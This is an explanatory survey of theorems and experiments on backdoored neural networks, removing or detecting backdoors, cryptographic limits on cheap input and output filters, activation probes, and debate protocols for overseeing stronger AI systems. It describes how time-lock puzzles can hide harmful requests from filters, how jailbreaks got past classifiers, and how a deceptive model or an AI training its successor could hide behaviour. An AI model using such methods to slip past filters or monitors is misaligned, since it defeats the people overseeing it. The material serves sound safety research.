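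To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks *z* first and then draws *A* at random from the matrices that make *Az* tiny. Write *N*(*A*) for the number of vectors that would serve as *z* for a given matrix. Drawing *A* in this way makes each matrix more or less likely than honest drawing would, by the factor *N*(*A*)/E[*N*], where E[*N*] is the average of *N* over honest matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that *N* varies little from matrix to matrix, in the sense that

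E[*N*²] ≤ (1 + *o*(1)) · E[*N*]²,

where *o*(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows relative to *m*. The factor is therefore usually close to 1, and planting hardly changes the distribution of matrices. Honest networks contain such vectors too, so the dishonest trainer differs from the honest one mainly in knowing one. For everyone else, finding a comparable vector from *A* alone would mean solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

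No inspector, however powerful, can have an advantage greater than about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms, where *m* is the number of rows and *n* the number of inputs. With a thousand rows and a million inputs, this is about 0.03, so an inspector given one of the two kinds at random could identify it at most about 51.5 per cent of the time. The advantage shrinks as *n* grows relative to *m*, but too slowly to be negligible in the cryptographic sense, and an efficient test achieves roughly this advantage.

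The small experiments are less conclusive. For matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, the best vectors that three search algorithms found gave values of *Az* 200 to 400 million times larger than the planted vector did. But the planted vector was stronger than the statistical theorem allows, and the claim that such strong backdoors are undetectable is still a conjecture. A demonstration on pictures of clothing reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. At that size, √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57, which guarantees very little, and Bogdanov and colleagues left exact estimates at such sizes to future work.

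The class also excludes many familiar networks. A classifier that sorts pictures into ten categories usually ends by reducing many numbers to ten, which violates the condition on distances. The class excludes language models too, because their training adjusts every layer. Bogdanov and colleagues cite two other 2026 constructions that target more practical image classifiers, but with weaker notions of undetectability. They also suggest a benign use for their own construction. A trainer could prove who trained a model by revealing *z*, which nobody else could have found.

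### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses a technique from the 1980s to remove backdoors without having to detect them. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo *n* gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, we can pick a random *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then use it again to add the two results, so that the *u* cancels. Each of the three calls has a 15 per cent chance of error, so the final answer is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. Repeating this with fresh values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if nobody knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

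In machine learning, the defender wants to produce a model that is essentially the same whether or not the supplied one had a backdoor. The defender must first confirm that the supplied model is accurate on average, which takes only a modest number of labelled examples. The only security assumption concerns the true labels, which the attacker does not control.

Suppose the true labels are close to a linear function of *n* numbers, and inputs are evenly spread over a known convex region. The defender wants the label of an input that an attacker has chosen. The defender picks two random points on a line through that input, gets the suspect model's labels for both, and extrapolates linearly to the input. The points are chosen so that each, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the region. The model is therefore probably right about both, whichever input the attacker targeted. Repeating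 this and taking the median of the results removes occasional bad answers.

The number of queries does not grow with *n*, and the method needs no labelled examples beyond those for the accuracy check. Learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples proportional to *n*. However, extending the line magnifies errors. With 1,000 input numbers, the guarantee requires the suspect model's error at most points to be 20,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the answer. The attacker can still steer the answer within that accepted error. If the noise in the true labels is benign, an improved version magnifies errors somewhat less and prevents the attacker from biasing the average answer. Another version handles polynomials of degree *d*, but it magnifies errors by a factor of about (*nd*²)^*d*, which is 16 million for 1,000 input numbers and degree 2.

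A different method produces an entire clean model. Any function on strings of bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of ones in some set of positions is odd. If the true labels are close to a function in which every parity that appears has a substantial weight, as in a shallow decision tree, an accurate model must contain the same parities, wherever the attacker put the errors. The defender lists these parities with a known algorithm and estimates new weights for them from labelled examples, so the attacker's choices do not carry over to the new model.

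In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested a simpler defence, which averages the model's outputs on noisy copies of an input. A trainer who knows how much noise to expect can defeat this defence by corrupting the model's outputs on all inputs near a chosen one. The newer methods instead query the model far from that input.

Any such method has to assume something about the true labels, because securely removing a backdoor is impossible for arbitrary distributions. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. To use it on a chatbot, someone would first have to find structure of this kind in the correct replies.

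### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still recognise an input that activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, work from the Alignment Research Center, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model *f* from some class of models that answer 0 or 1.
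2. Chance picks a trigger from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second model from the class that disagrees with *f* on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or the second model with the trigger, and must say which. The defender can read the model in full.

Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two models that agree on almost every input and pick an input where the models differ. A defender would then have no way to tell which model was the original.

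With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. For neural networks this is roughly in line with the number of weights. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence therefore works well when ε is far smaller than 1/VC.

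The defender wins by relearning the model. Suppose the VC dimension is a million and the two models disagree on one input in a billion. The defender draws 200 million inputs, labels them with the suspect model, and trains a new predictor on them. The chance that the two models disagree on any input in this batch is at most 20 per cent, and the predictor errs on at most 0.5 per cent of inputs. The defender repeats this many times with fresh batches and reports a backdoor if most of the predictors disagree with the suspect model on the input being checked. The proof bounds the overall chance of failure at about 1.5 per cent.

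The general learning method behind this proof takes exponential time. If a class has an efficient learning algorithm, however, the defender can use that instead, which makes the defence efficient too.

But no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. In the proof, the original model is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin flips. The backdoored model gives the opposite answer on the trigger alone. The proof uses an intermediate program that behaves like the original but stores its answer to the trigger separately, with a version of the secret key that works only on other inputs. Obfuscation hides this change. Without the full key, the stored answer looks random, so flipping it cannot be detected either. Even with the complete program and the trigger, the defender can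 do only negligibly better than guessing.

Some models allow a defence that takes much less computation than relearning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input's bits until it reaches an answer. If the bits are random, each question halves the share of inputs that follow a given path. Suppose the trigger reaches its answer after *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the backdoored one. The trees disagree on every input that follows both paths, which is at least 2^−(*a*+*b*) of all inputs. If they disagree on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, *a* or *b* must be 30 or more. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million gets that deep, so the trigger almost certainly gets that deep in the backdoored tree. The defender therefore rejects inputs that reach such depths.

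This defence evaluates the tree once and uses its structure instead of relearning its behaviour. Christiano and colleagues ask whether similar defences exist for other classes of functions. They have not yet found a natural class that it is possible to efficiently defend but not efficiently learn. The Center's later no-coincidence conjecture concerns the broader question of what an algorithm can infer from a network's structure.

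### What the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 change

These theorems are conditional, so the December 2026 statement by Anthropic and OpenAI about weaknesses in cryptography could undermine their assumptions but cannot refute the theorems themselves. Some of the assumptions are more vulnerable than others.

The signature-based backdoor is the safest from new cryptographic attacks, because if one signature scheme were broken, others could replace it. Its theorem would stop applying only if no one-way functions existed. The white-box construction of 2022 and the backdoor in Bogdanov and colleagues rely on the hardness of problems on arbitrary lattices, whereas the quantum attack that CIRG assessed works on structured ones. None of the theorems assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted. One special case in Bogdanov and colleagues, with a single row in the first layer, needs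 lattice problems to resist attacks that run for much longer than those the main theorem considers, so an improved attack might affect it first.

The obfuscation results are the most vulnerable, because the best-supported constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation combine several assumptions, including one from elliptic-curve cryptography that a large quantum computer would break. People knew about this quantum weakness before 2026. The companies have also restricted access to their findings, so outsiders may not know every affected problem.

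If an assumption failed, inspectors would not always benefit. An efficient algorithm for the relevant lattice problems would expose the 2022 backdoor in random features. It would not expose Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, because the proof that their model looks honest uses no hardness assumption. It would instead let outsiders find similar pairs of inputs themselves, in both honest and dishonest models.

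### A model that deceives

Some alignment researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it detects that it is being trained, then acts differently when it detects signs of deployment. From outside, this looks like a backdoor triggered by those signs, which is partly why the Alignment Research Center began studying backdoors.

The analogy is weakest on how the behaviour enters the model. A malicious trainer chooses where to hide the backdoor and keeps a secret key, but gradient descent has no key, and nothing in it selects weights whose hidden behaviour can be found only by solving a lattice problem. In the 2022 random-feature model, an inspector who sees the doctored random numbers cannot efficiently tell them from genuine ones, but developers who drew the numbers themselves would know that nobody had planted a key in them. The theorems therefore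 do not show that developers would be unable to detect deception that arises in their own ordinary training runs.

The proofs show that, if their assumptions hold, no efficient method of reading weights can catch every backdoor. A developer who claims that a tool would detect deception therefore needs a reason to think that training produces networks the tool can read. The absence of a secret key is only partly reassuring, because trained networks are hard to understand even when nobody has deliberately obscured them. Experiments in which researchers plant backdoors in language models bear more directly on whether a tool can detect deception.

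The defences also apply imperfectly to deceptive models. The statistical condition seems plausible for such a model, since training would probably have removed bad behaviour that appeared often. But the winning strategy in the game relies on the trigger being random, whereas a deceptive model would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about whether people were testing it. Relearning the model from its own answers might also recreate whatever led to the deception.

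The theorems apply more directly when the trainer is an adversary, as when a company downloads a model from a malicious stranger or an employee tampers with a training run. An AI system that helped train its successor could also be an adversary if it had its own reasons to hide something. Developers could then choose the random numbers themselves and verify that the training run used them. This would block the backdoors in random features and Gaussian matrices, but not one that the system had written into the architecture or the training data.

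## Proofs that a cheap filter cannot guard a stronger model

Developers often put filters around a model when they cannot be sure how it will behave. An input filter rejects prompts likely to draw a harmful answer, and an output filter checks the answers. Filters are usually smaller AI models, such as Meta's Llama Guard. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden. When someone finds a new one, updating a filter costs much less than retraining the model.

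Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models that accept harmful requests in a form that no filter that uses sufficiently little compute can distinguish from ordinary prompts.

### A lock that takes time to open

The proofs use time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. The maker of a puzzle can lock a message inside it quickly, but anyone else needs a long and predictable amount of computation to get the message out. In the 1996 version, the key to the message is

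*r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*,

the remainder when *r*^(2ᵗ) is divided by *n*, which is the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. A solver has to start with *r* and square it *t* times, taking the remainder each time. The maker knows the primes, so the maker can first replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which leaves a far smaller power to compute.

Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, *r* is 2 and *t* is 10. The solver squares ten times. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16, which is the answer. With primes hundreds of digits long and *t* in the billions, the maker saves almost all the work. Nobody has proved that solvers lack a shortcut of their own, so the puzzle relies on a hardness assumption. If it holds, extra processors help little, because each squaring needs the result of the previous one.

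With some further processing, a locked message looks random to any filter that lacks the time to open it, while a model with more time can still read the request inside. A gap in computing power is therefore enough to hide the request from the filter. The prompt must also look ordinary, which is possible because ordinary text involves many arbitrary choices of wording, and these can carry hidden information.

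### The theorem on input filters

Let *G* be a program that imitates innocent users and whose prompts vary enough to have room for a puzzle. Let *M* be a model that takes about *t* steps to produce each token. If the 1996 puzzle is secure, there is a constant ε between 0 and 1 such that, for every such *G* and *M*, someone could build a modified model *M*′ and a program *G*′ with these properties:

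- Given a harmful request, *G*′ writes a prompt that *M*′ answers almost exactly as *M* would answer the request itself.
- *M*′ behaves just like *M* on nearly all prompts from *G*.
- No filter that takes far fewer than *t*^ε steps can distinguish the prompts of *G*′ from those of *G* with more than a small advantage.

A filter that uses less compute than the model could therefore block the harmful prompts only by blocking innocent ones about as often. Its advantage over guessing shrinks as the numbers in the puzzle get longer, though more slowly than cryptographers usually require.

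"Cheaper" here means that the ratio of the model's running time to the filter's grows as the model's running time grows. If ε were ½ and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than a million steps. It would not cover a filter that took ten billion, a hundredth of the model's total. The theorem does not give the value of ε, so nobody can use it to check whether a particular filter takes too few steps to guard the model.

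The final version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) defends the gap as realistic on the grounds that the newest Llama Guard has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest chatbots. But the number of parameters mostly reflects total work, while solving a time-lock puzzle takes many steps in sequence. A model's layers run in sequence, and a large model may have only a few times as many as a small one. The gap is more plausible when a model writes out thousands of words of reasoning before it answers and its filter gives a verdict at once.

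Ball and colleagues also proved versions that cover every polynomial-time filter, even one slower than the model. The attacker in these versions either shares a secret key with the model, which requires only one-way functions, or uses a public key that the model publishes, which requires public-key encryption. Letting the filter rewrite prompts does not necessarily help, because a hidden request can survive any kind of editing that a watermark can survive.

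### The theorem on output filters

An output filter has more information because it receives both the prompt and the answer. The output theorem concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. They represent harm by a measure *H* that scores each output, with zero for harmless ones. Neither the model nor the filter can query *H* while running.

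If time-lock puzzles exist, then for every model *M* there is a model *M*′ with a similar running time, and a measure *H*′, such that *H*′ rates outputs of *M*′ as harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from outputs of *M*. This result no longer requires the filter to use less compute than the model. The filter may run for any polynomial in the model's running time, because the puzzle takes exponentially longer to solve. The result depends instead on the filter having less computing time than the outside world, where the harm eventually appears.

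The theorem is this general because it uses its own definition of harm, *H*′, under which an output is harmful if a puzzle hidden inside it contains something harmful. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, as in plain instructions for making a bomb. In the input theorem, *M*′ answers the hidden request openly, so a system that filters both inputs and outputs might still block the answer. To get past both filters, the answer would have to be hidden too, and the recipient would have to do the work of unlocking it.

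Ball and colleagues conclude that ultimately "the only way to judge the level of harm" of an output is to carry it out in the world. That may be true of *H*′, but people often judge a plan without carrying it out. The theorem also assumes that the filter works alone, whereas in an interactive proof a weak verifier can question the stronger system.

### Which models the theorems cover

*M*′ is a new model that someone has deliberately built around *M*, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, notes on a lecture that Greg Gluch, one of the paper's co-authors, gave at MIT in April 2026. The theorem does not show that an honestly trained model is open to attack. Earlier coverage in Quanta Magazine was less careful. The headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), suggests that every filtered model can be broken. Gluch told the magazine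 that the answer is a resounding no when asked whether people can align models externally without understanding how they work inside.

Ball and colleagues reply that a filter imposed by an outside party that cannot see the model's weights has to work for every model. This is a good argument for giving regulators access to the weights, because a regulator who can only send prompts might be dealing with *M*′. The argument is weaker for developers who filter their own models, since they know how they trained them. The theorem also gives them no failure rate, because it proves that certain prompts exist but does not show how often real users would find one.

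Experiments cover only part of this. Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two open filters. Llama Guard 2 (8 billion parameters) let through 34 per cent, and ShieldGemma (2 billion) let through 79 per cent. These look like ordinary mistakes by small classifiers, and better training might correct them.

An attack by Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, inspired by the theorem, is more relevant. It drew forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots by exploiting a difference between what the chatbots could work out and what their safeguards could. Quanta Magazine reports that the attack got past filters, but Ball and colleagues describe it as beating safeguards inside the models, which their theorem does not cover.

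NIST, the US standards agency, has announced a different proof, modelled on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*. It shows that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adaptive attack, and NIST recommends continual monitoring and updates. Updates can stop known jailbreaks, but they would not remove the limit that Ball and colleagues proved, which applies to every filter below the threshold, including updated ones.

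### Does judgement need as much intelligence?

The 2025 paper argues from these theorems that an aligned system's "intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment". It compares the model to a brain in a vat, with one filter on incoming messages and another on outgoing ones. If the filters are much weaker than the model, the input theorem applies. If they are equally strong, people could use the filter instead of the untrusted model, and they would also have to align the filter.

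Ball and colleagues use the same reasoning against Scientist AI, a system proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that would explain the world without pursuing goals and could monitor AI agents. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guard must be as intelligent as the agent it oversees, so Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the agent.

One answer is that the guard and the agent might be trustworthy for different tasks, even if they use the same amount of compute. People may want an agent that acts in the world and a guard that only assesses, and the input theorem does not rule out a guard as strong as the agent. Marinov and Fitzgerald say so explicitly in their notes, but they warn that prompts designed for the guard might fool it too.

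A more basic problem is that the filter in the proof fails because it cannot run for long enough. Opening a time-lock puzzle takes a great many squarings but no understanding of the world. Given as many steps as *M*′, a simple program could extract the hidden request and pass it to a modest classifier. The input theorem therefore supports the claim that a guard may need about as much computation as the model, but not that it needs as much intelligence.

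The final version of the paper has a new title and an abstract that no longer mentions judgement, although the conference's website still lists it as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. The new conclusion is that filtering needs access to the model's internals and about as much computation as the model, so spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. This conclusion goes further than the input theorem, which does not apply to filters that take between *t*^ε and *t* steps. The theorem also limits a filter's running time, which does not determine how a company should divide its budget.

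### Classifiers that developers run

Developers measure how often their filters fail against people trying to break them. Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers increased compute use by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of users' traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor built around a probe, a very small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent to a separate classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores.

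The table compares this system with three others that Anthropic tested by paying people to attack them. A jailbreak counts as serious if, on more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it drew at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Added computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
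|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The probe greatly reduced the cost. Its effect on security is less certain, because the last row reflects one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, and we would expect between one and two at the rate in the row above. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

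A two-stage system saves compute by running its more demanding second stage only on prompts that a low-compute first stage flags. If the first stage reads only the prompt, the input theorem still applies, because that stage could not identify which disguised prompts to send on. Anthropic's probe is different because it reads the model's own computations. A model has to decode a hidden request before it can follow it, and the request may then be visible in the activations. The theorem does not rule out detecting it there. Detection is not guaranteed, however, because a malicious builder with cryptographic tools might make those computations unreadable.

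Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has taken a similar approach, deploying probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Also running Flash on 8 per cent of prompts reduced errors further, though the margins of error were wide. None of these methods did much to stop attackers who adapted to the defence.

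Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). They set it and several text-reading monitors to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions in a calibration set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, while a monitor using the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7 per cent. The probe flagged 0.56 per cent of ordinary coding sessions. With 64 simultaneous users, it reduced the monitored model's output speed by 4.8 per cent, or by 0.6 per cent with an extra processor.

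When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks, the probe cut the estimated attack success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. But the attackers had never faced the probe, so they had no chance to adapt to it. Text-reading monitors did better than the probe on isolated requests when false-alarm rates were low.

These results support Ball and colleagues' view that access to a model's internals is valuable. But they count against the claim that safety needs resources matching the model's, at least for models not built to deceive. A probe can be tiny because the model has already done the hard computation. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe would work on a model that deliberately tries to evade it, which is the kind of model the theorems describe.

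There is no sign that the theorem caused the move to probes. All three developers stress the cost of running a second language model, and Cunningham and colleagues do not cite Ball and colleagues. Probing dates from 2016, and Anthropic had already published work in 2025 on making classifiers cheaper by reusing a model's activations. Anthropic switched to classifiers that read prompts and answers together because testing showed that attackers could make harmful answers look innocent when read alone.

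Anthropic has also kept an external classifier as its second stage. In a test on past attacks, the probe and the classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. So far, the theorem has most clearly influenced research into attacks, through the work of Fairoze and colleagues.

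## Protocols that let a weak judge check a strong system

The theorems on filters assume that a filter works alone. A weak judge can achieve much more by having two strong systems argue with each other. In the protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards only that system.

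Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument rather than every point for and against every destination. That can be enough, because a debater with a better reply at any stage would have used it.

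This reasoning works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues made that their central claim, and said that its truth in a given setting is an empirical question. Later theorists have looked for debate rules that make the claim provably true.

### Why ideal debate reaches PSPACE

To get a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an efficient algorithm *H* and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Without any debate, *H* can answer the questions in P. If one system supplies a piece of evidence *x*, *H* can confirm every "yes" in NP, where the answer is "yes" if some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 for the question *q*. If a second system may reply with *y*, the answer is "yes" if some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every *y*. In other words, the first system has an opening statement that no reply can defeat. Each further statement adds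 another "for some" (∃) or "for every" (∀):

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1.

By a standard theorem, formulas of this kind can express every question in PSPACE, as long as the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question. A judge who can settle only questions in P without help can therefore settle every question in PSPACE by watching perfect debaters.

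A simpler example shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose a company made 1,024 payments, and a debater, Alice, claims that they total £5,000,000, when the true total is £4,999,000. The judge has time to look up only one payment. Alice must first give separate totals for the first 512 payments and the last 512. The judge checks that the two totals add up to £5,000,000, so at least one must be wrong. The other debater, Bob, has added up the payments and says which half is wrong. Alice then splits that half into two groups of 256, and the debate continues in the same way.

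Each round halves the number of payments in dispute, so after ten rounds only one is left, and Alice has made a false claim about it. The judge looks it up and Bob wins. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false half to point to, and the last payment would have matched Alice's figure. The judge does ten additions and one look-up. A list a thousand times as long would need only about ten more rounds.

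Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes up to 2ⁿ, which takes about *n* rounds. But Bob has to know which half of the count is wrong, and there may be exponentially many numbers to check. They therefore call their results "analogies only" and do not expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges. The questions were physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers added cross-examination, which lets an opponent question a saved copy of the debater that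 hasn't seen how the debate continued. Debaters could also gain by being overconfident. If the honest answer is that something is 98 per cent likely, a debater who says 99.99 per cent will look better 98 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore scored the accuracy of the probabilities instead of counting wins.

Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for the obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate, but they describe how to construct one. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either arrived at something true or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The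 honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being the faulty one.

The halving debate fails in the same way when Bob can't compute the sums. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a company published as a challenge. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose we divide the possible values of its smaller prime factor into 1,024 ranges and assign 1 to the range that contains the factor and 0 to the others. The true total is 1, but Alice claims that the number is prime, so she says that the total is 0 and that each half also adds up to 0. Without the factors, Bob can't tell which half she has wrong.

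Bob knows that one of the two halves is wrong but not which, because anyone who could always tell would be able to factor the number. Bob can only guess, and has a one in 1,024 chance of guessing right ten times in a row. Even after ten right guesses, the last range contains far too many candidates for the judge to check. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, and needs no more computing power than Bob.

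Barnes and Christiano use a similar example but doubt that it would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. They found the physics arguments more worrying because honest arguments looked much like them. Writing out less than half of one honest argument took about 30 steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a step to side with the honest debater.

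Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify within that limit. This shrinks the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, which is much like NP except that the verifier may use randomness. They consider this a serious loss, because an expert may be right to feel 90 per cent confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

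### Writing out the whole argument

One repair, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make Alice write out all *T* steps of a task. Some steps are questions for a human, and for these Alice predicts what a person would say. Bob then points to one step he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, asking a person if it is a question for a human.

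Bob can now find any error by going through the steps, so obfuscation no longer works. In this setting, an honest debater provably needs only slightly more computing time than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The table lists the resources required, ignoring constant factors. *S* is the memory the task needs, and *l* is the length of a question to a human. The first row is for a version of the halving debate in which Alice states what the memory contained halfway through the task and Bob picks the half to dispute.

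| Setting | Time for an honest debater | Time for the judge | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers are fixed, no cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | a fixed number |
| Human answers are fixed, with cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | a fixed number |
| Human answers vary, with cross-examination | *K*² *T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

The last row covers questions on which people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice might predict that 75 per cent of people would see such a flaw in a particular study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

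*K* measures how much small errors in these predictions affect the final conclusion. If the probability of every human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than *K*δ. The protocol saves human effort only if *K* is much smaller than √*T*. The constant is also large, so even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed question in the protocol as the paper sets it out. The researchers also checked this theorem in the proof assistant Lean, with different constants. The result shows how the human effort grows, but developers could not plan from these numbers.

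The main limitation is that an argument broken into steps people can check may be too long to write out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may have learned shortcuts from its training data that people would need a vast number of steps to justify. Suppose Alice's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 simpler steps to explain to a person. Alice could write out her 1,000 steps and expand only the one Bob chooses, which takes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But if neither debater can tell which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong, Bob doesn't know which to choose, and the obfuscation problem returns.

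*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem the argument relies on. In the factoring debate, Bob could multiply two secret primes and ask Alice which range contains the smaller one. Bob chose the primes, so he knows the answer even if he can't factor the product. If Alice fails, the judge has reason to doubt her claims about RSA-2048. But this works only for some kinds of problem.

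### Why human judgement has to stay a black box

A classical interactive proof needs only one prover. One reason to train two debaters instead is that the method used to prove IP = PSPACE does not work on human judgement. The method turns a computation into a polynomial and evaluates it at points that never occur when the program runs, which requires the program's code. Nobody has such code for human judgement, so a protocol can only ask people questions and record their answers.

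Complexity theorists call such a black box an oracle. A theorem relativizes if, for any oracle, it remains true when every party can query that oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because it is false for some oracles, but the theorem that debate can settle everything in PSPACE does. The debaters narrow the dispute to one step, and if that step is an oracle query, the judge makes the query. According to UK AISI's alignment team, an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety.

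*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the obstacle for a single prover, citing a proof by other researchers that no relativizing interactive proof can cover every computation. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if a person would approve each of its 1,000 clauses. If a prover says all of them are fine but one is not, a judge who checks only a few will probably miss it. A second debater can point to the bad clause, but only if that debater can find it.

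### Estimating instead of refuting

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Bob only has to estimate probabilities, and Alice has to show that they are wrong. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
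3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice gains points if these new estimates imply a change in the direction Alice chose, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's estimate for that subclaim. At the end, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

The points at stake grow each round. Alice also gets points at the start if the answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

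Suppose Alice claims again that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob says that exactly one range contains the smaller factor, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being the one. These figures are consistent with Bob's view that the number is not prime, so Alice gains nothing in this round, whichever direction Alice chose. Alice can then pick a range and say that 10 per cent is too high. If the true answer then came out, Alice would gain 0.1 points nine times in ten and lose 0.9 points one time in ten, which averages to

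0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Unless Alice knows something about where the factor is, the false argument earns nothing.

The theorem says that Bob can always do roughly this well on average. For any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob whose estimates Alice can't distinguish from the truth by more than a small margin. If Alice makes *q* subclaims in each of *d* rounds about questions of length *n*, and may gain at most η points by lying, Bob needs a circuit of size proportional to

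*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²,

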